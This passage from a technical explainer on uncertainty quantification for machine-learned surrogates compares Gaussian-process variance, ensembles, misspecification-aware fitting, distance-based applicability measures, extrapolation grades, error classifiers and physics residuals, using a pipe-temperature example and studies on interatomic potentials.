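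*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) considers it harmless in most cases to assume that the function belongs to the space. It objects only to assuming that the function's norm is known, because engineers can't yet derive the norm from what they know about a system. The view that membership is usually safe to assume suits Matérn kernels better than the squared-exponential kernel.

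Fiedler and colleagues partly avoid the problem of the unknown norm by replacing it, for safety purposes, with a limit on how fast the function can change, which an engineer may be able to estimate. On the pipe, the dip's steepest slope is about 15 °C per metre. An operator who knew that limit could conclude from the readings at 3 and 7 metres that, ignoring noise, the wall at 5 metres is between 44 and 98 °C, which is correct but too wide a range to be much help.

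The other way is to ask only where the bound is largest. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to plan where to measure. The norm matters much less there, because it multiplies the standard deviation by the same number everywhere and so doesn't affect which place has the largest one. A threshold based on a tolerated error in degrees still requires the norm's value.

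### Distance and difficulty

The bound uses one norm for the whole function, so it can't show that the function is harder to predict in one unvisited place than in another. The variance of a stationary Gaussian process can't show this either. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* shows how much this can matter in practice.

A turbulence closure is the part of a flow simulation that estimates the effect of eddies too small to simulate. The researchers replaced one with a surrogate that has two inputs, which measure how strongly the flow stretches and how strongly it rotates, and three outputs between −1 and 1. The true answers came from a known formula rather than physical sensors, so the researchers could check every prediction on a grid of 490,000 points. The sign of a quantity *D* in the formula determines which of its branches applies. In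 two tests, the researchers trained the surrogate only on inputs from one side of *D* = 0 and then tested it on both sides.

They compared an exact Gaussian process, a Gaussian process with 1,000 inducing points, an ensemble of 40 small networks, Monte Carlo dropout, and stochastic variational inference, which trains one network with a probability distribution over its weights. The table gives the root-mean-square errors.

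| Method | Trained on all inputs | Trained on *D* ≥ 0 | Trained on *D* ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0005 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0008 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Stochastic variational inference | 0.0009 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.0017 | 0.021 | 0.059 |

The exact Gaussian process was the most accurate method throughout, yet its error grew about 800-fold in one test and 1,300-fold in the other. Its accuracy on familiar inputs did not predict this growth.

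When the training inputs had *D* ≤ 0, the largest errors were at (−0.5, 0.5) on the study's logarithmic axes, not at the point farthest from the data. If those are base-10 logarithms, the two inputs there are about 0.3 and 3. A plausible explanation is that the function is steep at this point and almost flat at the farthest points, since most of its change occurs when the inputs are between 0 and 10.

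For every method except the ensemble, variance followed distance from the training data, so it was not highest where the errors were largest. The ensemble's variance matched the pattern of the errors better because its members' predictions differ most where the function is hard to extrapolate. But it was too low along the border of the training data, where a warning would first be needed if a simulation drifted out of the familiar region.

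Distance was still a useful guide. In the other test, the variance of all five methods rose outside the training region and broadly followed the error. The researchers judged that the exact Gaussian process gave the best uncertainty in the *D* ≤ 0 test, despite the misplaced peak. It could work well for a warning that only has to separate the trained side from the untrained side, but it would not work well for one that has to rank the untrained points by risk.

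Dropout did worst. Its miscalibration area, the average gap between stated and actual coverage over all band widths, was 0.49 and 0.44 in the two tests, out of a possible 0.5. The paper gives a dropout rate of 0.1%, which would leave almost every unit active in every run, so the tiny spread in its predictions may come more from that setting than from the method.

### Mistakes that every member makes

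An ensemble's advantage on the turbulence problem came from disagreement between its members. This advantage disappears when they all make the same mistake. Write the prediction of member *m* as

$$\hat{y}_m(x) = f(x) + b(x) + e_m(x)$$

where *b* is the error that all members share and *eₘ* is the member's own. The spread depends only on the *eₘ*, so adding members makes its estimate more precise but never reveals *b*.

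Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this with far more ensemble members than most engineers could practically train, in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions, in place of a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. The dataset contained 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite, or one or two layers of graphene, mostly from simulations at 300 to 900 kelvin. A tenth of the arrangements served as the test set.

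The researchers built four ensembles of 100 members each:

| Ensemble | How the members differ | Energy error on the test set (meV per atom) |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Each trains on a random resample of the data | 9.2 |
| Dropout | Each has different units switched off | 6.3 |
| Random initialisation | Each starts from different weights | 6.2 |
| Snapshot | Each is a copy saved at a different stage of one training run | 7.2 |

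On familiar arrangements, the average spread was about as large as the average error, except in the bootstrap ensemble, where the spread was often too small, particularly for forces. Successive frames of one simulation are very similar, so resampling them hardly changes the training data.

Kurniawan and colleagues squeezed and stretched perfect crystals by changing the lattice spacing, the distance over which the atomic pattern repeats, by up to 10% either way. They calculated the energy at each spacing with both the ensembles and the quantum-mechanical method. For graphene and graphite, the predictions near the normal spacing were good and the bands contained the true values. For diamond, most of the true values lay outside the bands, whereas perfectly calibrated bands of the same width, one standard deviation on each side, would have missed only about a third. When the researchers stretched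 the diamond, its true energy rose, but the predicted energy levelled off, and the ensemble members largely agreed on this unphysical result.

As the spacing moved away from the training data, the spread at first rose more slowly than the error, so the growth ratio was already below one. The spread then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. All four ensembles behaved this way on all three materials, although for graphene and graphite the researchers had to extend the range to 20% to see it. A Gaussian process with fixed settings stays at its prior variance once it gets there. With these ensembles, a warning could trigger for a moderately compressed crystal but not for a severely compressed one, which is a worse fault than a threshold that is too high.

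The cause of this overconfidence is still unclear. One possible cause is that the networks' tanh units flatten out, which would make the ensemble members agree. To check this, the researchers looked at the last layer's outputs for graphene. At a spacing of 2.0 ångströms, almost a fifth below normal, the outputs were stuck at the extremes, while at 2.3 ångströms, where the ensemble's spread was larger, they were more varied. This fits the explanation, but the outputs were also stuck at the extremes near the normal spacing, where the networks were accurate. SchNet, a potential with a different design, also gave overconfident predictions, and in some cases its spread levelled off.

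Raising the dropout rate above the original 10%, to make the ensemble members differ more, widened the uncertainty bands for stretched diamond but barely changed them for compressed diamond. At 80%, the network could no longer learn and predicted almost the same energy at every spacing.

### More data, smaller variance, same error

Shared errors are particularly stubborn when no setting of the model can reproduce the true function. This is misspecification, and extra data make the warning worse. Suppose a simulator gives the wall temperature at *N* evenly spaced points over the first 10 metres of a long pipe. The true profile is 80 − 2*x* + 0.05*x*², which is slightly curved, and the surrogate is a straight line. With plenty of data, the best line is 79.2 − 1.5*x*. It is 0.8 °C too low at 10 metres and 10.8 °C too low at 20 metres, where it predicts 49.2 °C and the true temperature is 60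 °C. Ordinary regression gives these epistemic standard deviations:

| Training points | Standard deviation at 10 m (°C) | Standard deviation at 20 m (°C) | Error at 20 m (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.20 | 10.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0075 | 0.020 | 10.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00075 | 0.0020 | 10.8 |

The variance measures only how precisely the data determine the best line. A million points determine it almost perfectly, so the low variance is correct. The residual variance does include the misfit, with a standard deviation of 0.37 °C, but it is the same at 20 metres as at 2.

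*Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* traces the problem to what Bayesian fitting minimises. Ideally, fitting would minimise the mismatch between the model's predicted distribution and the true outputs. That mismatch is hard to compute, so standard methods minimise an upper bound on it, the expected loss, which is lowest at a single best set of parameters. As data accumulate, the distribution over parameters shrinks to a point, even if that best set fits poorly.

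The paper's remedy is based on the fact that, when a simulator has almost no noise, any acceptable distribution over parameters must give some probability, for each training point, to parameters that match that point exactly. Otherwise, the true mismatch grows without limit as the noise vanishes. For each training point, the method therefore finds the parameters with the lowest total loss among those that reproduce the point exactly. It then draws a box around all these parameter sets and samples models uniformly from the box. For models that are linear in their parameters, training takes about twice as long as for ordinary Bayesian regression.

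On the long pipe, the lines from the first stage predict between 63.6 and 65.0 °C at 10 metres, so they just reach the true value of 65 °C, and they still do with a million points. At 20 metres they predict between 47.5 and 51.3 °C. This spread reflects the error far better than 0.002 °C does, but the range still misses the true value by almost 9 °C. The method guarantees coverage of the training points, which is little evidence of coverage at 20 metres, where the missing curvature has had another 10 metres to build up.

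Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, tested the method on a potential for tungsten. They trained on 7,000 energies and 122,853 force components from quantum-mechanical calculations. This gave one parameter set for each of the 129,853 values, and they drew 500 models from the resulting box. On new arrangements of atoms, the true value fell outside the range of the 500 predictions for 2.1% of energies and 3.3% of forces. If the true value had behaved like another draw from the box, this would have happened only 0.4% of the time, so the bounds are good but imperfect.

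They also calculated material properties that were not in the training data and compared the average error with the ensemble's standard deviation:

| Property of tungsten | Error divided by standard deviation, on average |
|---|---|
| Energy of 13 crystal structures | 1.21 |
| Volume of those structures | 0.52 |
| Stiffness of those structures | 0.89 |
| Energy of an extra atom squeezed into the crystal | 0.99 |
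| Surface energy | 0.24 |

The ensemble's full range contained the reference value for all of these properties, a much better result than that of the carbon ensembles. However, Perez and colleagues used a training set designed to cover as wide a variety of atomic surroundings as possible, so the new properties involved unfamiliar calculations on fairly familiar arrangements of atoms. The test is therefore strong evidence about misspecification but weak evidence about extrapolation.

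The method also needs nearly noise-free data and many more data points than parameters. The operator with five noisy thermometers has neither. Large neural networks usually fail the second requirement, but the method can be used on part of one. Perez and colleagues kept MACE-MPA-0, an existing network for 89 chemical elements, fixed and fitted a linear correction to its 256 internal features. Of the test energies, 1% fell outside the resulting range.

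### An input that the model never receives

In all these cases, the model received the inputs that determine the answer. Suppose instead that a surrogate predicts the wall temperature from position and water temperature but not wind speed, and that wind cools the wall by 0.5 °C for every metre per second.

Wind is not an input, so if the training records come from days with winds spread evenly between 0 and 8 m/s, the fit puts the variation due to wind into the residual variance. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* likewise describes the noise term in regression as covering variation that the inputs don't explain. Here the variation due to wind has a standard deviation of 1.15 °C, as large as the thermocouple noise. On a day with a 20 m/s gale, the prediction is 8 °C too high, which is nearly five times the combined standard deviation from wind and thermocouple noise.

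If the training records all come from calm days, even that allowance is missing, and the error in the gale is 10 °C. The epistemic variance is tiny in both cases because the model was trained on thousands of records with this position and water temperature.

No method for computing variance can fix this, because the variance depends only on the inputs and is therefore the same for the calm day and the gale. Fixed random functions helped in the earlier wind example only because the networks received the wind speed as an input.

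Adding the missing quantity as an input helps, as does collecting data in which it varies. The first step alone changes the warning, because once wind speed is an input to the Gaussian process, a gale lies far from the calm records.

Missing inputs can affect interatomic potentials as well as weather models. Potentials such as those for carbon and tungsten calculate each atom's energy from its local neighbourhood, so two crystals that differ only beyond that neighbourhood get the same predicted energy and the same variance, even if their true energies differ.

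### High variance where the prediction is right

Variance can also be high where error is low. In the turbulence study, the outputs were practically zero over the outer part of the input space. The ensemble's members agreed there and were right, but the exact Gaussian process had a larger standard deviation because its variance depends only on distance from the training data.

The method for misspecified models also sometimes greatly overestimated the error. For one surface of tungsten, the standard deviation of the 500 predictions was about 110 times the error of the best single model. Across all eleven surfaces, the standard deviation averaged about four times the error.

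An overly wide uncertainty band can make a prediction useless when another quantity depends exponentially on the predicted value. One example is the rate at which atoms move through a crystal, which depends on an energy barrier. At 1,000 kelvin, an uncertainty of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier makes the rate uncertain by a factor of about 3. An uncertainty of 0.4 electronvolts makes it uncertain by a factor of about 100, so the simulation hardly narrows down the rate. Overcautious bounds also hinder the search for better designs. Fiedler and colleagues found that the standard bounds in safe optimisation can be so conservative that the algorithm never explores.

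When variance is used as a warning, excess variance leads to unnecessary checks, and whether that is acceptable depends on what a missed error would cost. If measuring the pipe by hand costs €200 and an undetected cold spot costs €5,000, a check is worthwhile when the chance of a cold spot is above 200/5,000, or 4%, so the operator should accept up to 24 false alarms for each real one. If the check costs €2,000, the break-even chance is 40%, and a warning that is wrong more than 60% of the time isn't worth answering.

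## Checks to run beside the variance

A second check is most useful when it doesn't depend on the model's predictive variance. If the members of an ensemble share a mistake, their disagreement won't reveal it, but the query's distance from the training data might. Other checks use the surrogate's errors on known cases, or a physical law that the prediction should obey.

### Distance to the nearest training inputs

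The pipe's operator can find the distance to the nearest thermometer with a tape measure. A surrogate with twenty inputs in different units needs a rule for combining them, and a limit on the result. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, supply both. The result is the area of applicability, inside which the model's average error should match its cross-validation error, the one it makes when the modeller holds out one group of data, or fold, at a time. To find the area:

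1. Subtract the mean from each input and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each input by its importance in the model, such as the rise in squared error when its values are shuffled.
3. Find the distance from the query to the nearest training input.
4. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training inputs. The result is the dissimilarity index.
5. Compute the same index for every training input, using the nearest one in a different fold.
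6. Discard outliers, meaning values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. The largest remaining value is the threshold.

On the pipe, position is the only input and the average distance between thermometers is 3.8 metres. If each thermometer is its own fold, the nearest other one is always 1 metre away, so the threshold is 1/3.8 = 0.26. The index is 0.53 at both 5 and 10 metres, so both positions trigger a warning. If the operator instead uses the thermometers at 1, 2 and 3 metres as one fold and those at 7 and 8 as the other, the threshold rises to 6/3.8 = 1.58 and no position on the pipe triggers a warning. This second threshold goes with the larger error of predicting one group of thermometers from the other, so an operator who quotes it with the error from the first test would understate the error far from the thermometers.

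Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on an invented quantity that depended on climate and ranged from 0 to 1, so they knew its true value everywhere in Europe. A random forest trained on 50 random locations had a cross-validation error of 0.08. Its true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.44 outside. The dissimilarity index correlated at 0.71 with the size of the error, or 0.62 without the weighting by importance. The spread between the forest's trees, which many mapmakers use as their uncertainty estimate, did not follow the same pattern as the error. Over 972 such simulations, the error inside the area again matched the cross-validation error on average.

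These tests favour the method, because the inputs completely determined the invented quantity and missing data caused most of the error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship between the index and the error where the inputs predict poorly. They do so in *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which estimates trade at individual ports from satellite images and was off by a factor of 2.9 for the median US port. Over 60 random splits of the US ports, the rank correlation between the index and the held-out error was positive in 56 but averaged only 0.25. With a correlation this weak, the index can separate groups of ports but is a poor guide to the error at any single port.

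The dissimilarity index also has the same value whether the nearest training input is isolated or part of a dense cluster at the same distance. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count how many training inputs lie within the threshold distance. In simulations with 100 sampling points, a curve fitted to this count explained 74% of the variation in the true error when the points were random and 71% when they were clustered, compared with 57% and 40% for a curve fitted to the index. On a real map of plant species in South America, parts of the western Amazon had a low index but very few similar training points. The free CAST package, described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), computes both measures.

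Meyer and Pebesma call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee. One reason is that distances depend on how the modeller transforms the inputs. Replacing an input with its logarithm leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can move a query across the threshold. Another is that the index ignores variables missing from the model's inputs. Linnenbrink and colleagues note that geographic distance is still informative in that case, so with physical sensors the distance on the map is worth computing too.

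### The extrapolation grade

Materials scientists often use a different measure for interatomic potentials. An algorithm picks a small set of training points whose features are as spread out as possible, which means that the matrix *A* with those features as its rows has a determinant close to the largest available. The extrapolation grade of a query with features φ(*x*) is

$$\gamma(x) = \max_j \left|\left(\phi(x)\,A^{-1}\right)_j\right|$$

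The entries of φ(*x*)*A*⁻¹ are the weights that combine the chosen points to give the query. A grade above 1 means that at least one point needs a weight larger than 1. This magnifies any error the model makes at that point, so users treat such queries as extrapolation.

For a straight line fitted to the pipe, the features are 1 and *x*, and the most spread-out pair of thermometers is the one at 1 and 8 metres. The weights at position *x* are (8 − *x*)/7 and (*x* − 1)/7:

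| Position (m) | Grade, set at 1 and 8 m | Grade, set at 1 and 3 m | Grade, set at 7 and 8 m | Smaller of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (sensor) | 0.86 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |

With a single set, the grade is lower at the bare flange than at a thermometer. That would be right if the temperature followed a straight line, but the grade doesn't reflect the lack of measurements in the middle of the pipe.

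Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the grade with ensembles on tungsten. They first trained on strained crystals and simple defects and tested on more complicated defects. The grade flagged over 99% of the test structures. An ensemble of six potentials left about 33% unflagged when scored by disagreement on energy, and about 16% when scored by disagreement on force. Both methods were unreliable for single atoms, leaving some unflagged with force errors of up to 1 electronvolt per ångström and flagging others with errors of 0.05.

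Then they trained on 30 strained crystals and 30 tiny spheres of tungsten surrounded by vacuum, and tested on other kinds of structure, so that a perfect detector would flag everything. The grade flagged 75.4% of the structures and the ensemble flagged 0.076%. The ensemble's disagreement still rose with the error, so it ranked the structures well, but its threshold was too high. Shuang and colleagues had set the threshold from the training errors, and the atoms on the spheres' surfaces are so hard to fit that they raised it above the disagreement for almost every test structure.

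The grade failed for the same reason as on the pipe. The spheres and the crystals lie far apart, and a structure between them falls inside the span of the chosen set. To fix this, Shuang and colleagues choose a separate set for each group of similar structures and use the smallest of the resulting grades, as in the last column of the table. On a fractured piece of tungsten, this flagged many more atoms on the fracture surface than the ordinary grade did, and the newly flagged atoms had larger force errors.

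### A grade built into a foundation potential

In *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (October 2026), Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz also group the training data first. Their potentials cover much of the periodic table. For each element, they sort the training atoms into clusters with similar features. For each query, the program measures the distance to the centre of the nearest cluster, giving more weight to directions in which the cluster is narrow. The grade is this distance divided by a threshold, which is set from the cluster's training atoms so that 2% to 5% of all training atoms have a grade above 1.

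The result depends heavily on the features. In Lysogorskiy and colleagues' design, the usual choice, the potential's last hidden layer, carries at most 17 independent numbers. Describing the positions of an atom's *N* neighbours takes 3*N* − 3 numbers, so with seven or more neighbours, different surroundings can have identical features, which is another case of feature collapse. A second set of features gave the best rank correlation with the error but failed a simple test in which they pulled crystals apart. As the neighbours moved out of range, the features shrank towards zero, which happened to lie inside the training data. They settled on a third set, which ranked errors slightly less well but detected both stretching and compression.

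The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the force error on single atoms, for three potentials trained on the same 30,000 structures:

| Score | Familiar dataset | Unfamiliar dataset |
|---|---|---|
| New grade | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Older grade, one set per element | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Older grade, one set per cluster | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Disagreement of all three potentials | 0.72 | 0.85 |

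The ensemble was clearly better at ranking errors, but it needs three trained potentials, which takes a lot of computation at this scale. The new grade adds between under 1% and about 6% to the running time of a simulation. When Lysogorskiy and colleagues ran a foundation potential on a dataset unlike its training data, the grade flagged 28.9% of the atoms. The average force error was 0.123 electronvolts per ångström for unflagged atoms and 8.4 for flagged ones. For a potential trained on both datasets, the grade flagged only 3.0% of the same atoms.

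The gain was small on data similar to the training set. In a benchmark of predicted crystal energies, discarding the fifth of structures with a grade above 1 cut the average error from 17.7 to 16.3 millielectronvolts per atom. The grade measures how unfamiliar a structure is, and most of the errors in this benchmark had other causes.

### A classifier trained on known errors

If the surrogate's errors on many past cases are known, a second model can learn to predict which new cases the surrogate will get wrong. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, did this with a method called PROBE. They froze a trained potential, AIMNet2, and trained a small classifier to predict from its internal features for each atom whether its energy for a molecule was unreliable. They labelled a training molecule unreliable if the potential's error against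 the quantum-mechanical reference energy was at or above the median, 1.64 kilocalories per mole. The classifier adds less than 1% to the computation needed for a prediction.

They tested it on 3.76 million held-out molecules, 60% of which were reliable by this definition:

| Method | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| PROBE | 71.6% |
| Always answering "reliable" | 60.0% |
| Disagreement of four potentials, split at its median | 57.6% |

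The ensemble's rank correlation with the error was 0.229, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage in two ways. Splitting the molecules at the median labelled half of them unreliable when only 40% were, so even a perfect ranking could have scored no more than 90%. The score also measured disagreement on energy, which Shuang and colleagues found to be a much weaker guide than disagreement on force. This may partly explain why the ensemble in Lysogorskiy and colleagues' study did so much better. PROBE still gave more information from one potential than the ensemble did from four.

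PROBE misclassified more than a quarter of the molecules overall, but its probabilities are useful. For the 24% of molecules where it assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to either "reliable" or "unreliable", it was right 93.2% of the time. The average error was 0.71 kilocalories per mole among those it classified as reliable and 10.22 among those it classified as unreliable. The same design also worked on a second potential, MACE-OFF23, where it classified 80.5% of 50,195 molecules correctly.

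This approach is weak at warning of extrapolation because it learns from known errors, and there are none from the unseen region. A classifier trained on the pipe's errors at five thermometers would have no example of a bare flange. Mehdi and colleagues acknowledge that performance falls for chemistry absent from the training data, and they leave a true test, such as training on molecules of four light elements and testing on heavy halogens, to future work. They also ran PROBE on 2.4 million molecules from another source, and it labelled 82% of them reliable, but there are no reference energies to check that figure against.

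Tsakonas and colleagues note that representative examples of unknown inputs are rarely available, so they create their own. They make the small changes to real inputs that disturb the model most, then train the model to behave detectably differently on the altered inputs. This can teach a model where its data end, but it gives no information about the size of the errors beyond that point.

### Violations of a physical law

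Some predictions are clearly wrong because they contradict known physics. The Gaussian process's predictions rose again past the last thermometer, but the wall of an evenly insulated pipe must get cooler downstream as the water loses heat. Checking predictions against this rule requires no readings from beyond the last thermometer.

For surrogates of simulators, the check can use the simulator's own equations. Inserting the predicted field into the equations gives the residual, the amount by which their two sides differ, which is different from the residual variance. Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, tested this on surrogates that predict airflow around airfoils. The rank correlation between a case's residual and its error was 0.61 for the most accurate of their three network designs, and 0.40 and 0.85 for the other two. The residual identified the tenth of cases with the largest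 errors with an AUROC of about 0.9. Rejecting the tenth of cases with the largest residuals achieved about 67% of the error reduction that a perfect ranking would have, and combining the residual with an ensemble's spread raised this to about 91%.

The size of a residual is not the size of the error. Take an evenly heated metal bar whose ends are at known temperatures, and suppose that the prediction misses the heat equation by a constant *r* along the whole bar. The error *e* then satisfies *e''* = *r* with *e* = 0 at both ends, so its largest value is

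$$|e|_{\max} = \frac{|r|\,L^2}{8}$$

for a bar of length *L*. A residual of 0.1 °C per square metre means an error of at most 0.05 °C on a 2-metre bar and up to 5 °C on a 20-metre one. If nobody checks the ends as well, a prediction that is ten degrees too hot everywhere has no residual at all.

Solving for the error, as in this example, also works approximately for more complicated equations. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) replaces the equation with its linear approximation around the prediction and finds the error that would cancel the residual. Unlike the raw residual, this estimate is in the units of the prediction. But the approximation holds only if the prediction is close to the solution, so the estimate is least reliable for the worst predictions.

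In the airflow study, even the reference simulations had a nonzero residual, because the check resolves the flow too coarsely. Jabbary and Ghanavati prove that this sets a floor below which the residual carries no information, and that some errors don't change it at all. They also found that repeated corrections to a prediction raised the residual from 0.11 to 0.62 while the error in one velocity component fell from 3.92 to 2.29. A residual can therefore help identify bad cases, but training a surrogate to reduce it may not improve the predictions.

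The equation also has to describe the real object. The check on the pipe assumes even insulation, so it passes the smooth profile A, which falls steadily but is ten degrees wrong at 5 metres. It fails the true profile B, because the wall warms from 61 °C at the flange to 69 °C a metre further on. This problem is much smaller when the surrogate replaces a simulator, because the simulator uses the same equations as the check.

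### Which check catches which failure

| Failure | Check that can catch it | When that check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Variance stays flat in a gap or beyond the data | Distance to the nearest training inputs | The threshold comes from folds that are too far apart |
| Ensemble members share a mistake on an unfamiliar input | Distance, or an extrapolation grade computed for each cluster | The input is familiar and the mistake has another cause |
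| A network gives an unfamiliar input familiar features | Distance on the original inputs, or a physical residual | The difference lies in an input that counts for little in the distance |
| A familiar kind of input is hard to predict | A classifier trained on known errors | The errors on such inputs are unknown |
| The prediction breaks a known law | A physical residual | The law omits something, such as a bare flange |
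| The model lacks an input that matters | A new measurement at the query | Nobody can put a sensor there |

Running several checks raises the number of false alarms. If three checks each flag 5% of ordinary cases and their false alarms are independent, about 14% of ordinary cases trigger at least one. Setting each threshold to flag 1.7% brings the total back to about 5%, but the checks then miss more of the bad cases. Jabbary and Ghanavati instead combine the rankings from the residual and the ensemble into one score, which needs only one threshold. That works well when both scores tend to rise together, but a case that ranks high on only one can end up in the middle of the combined list. If only one check can detect a failure, such as a gap that leaves the variance flat, keeping that check's own threshold is safer.
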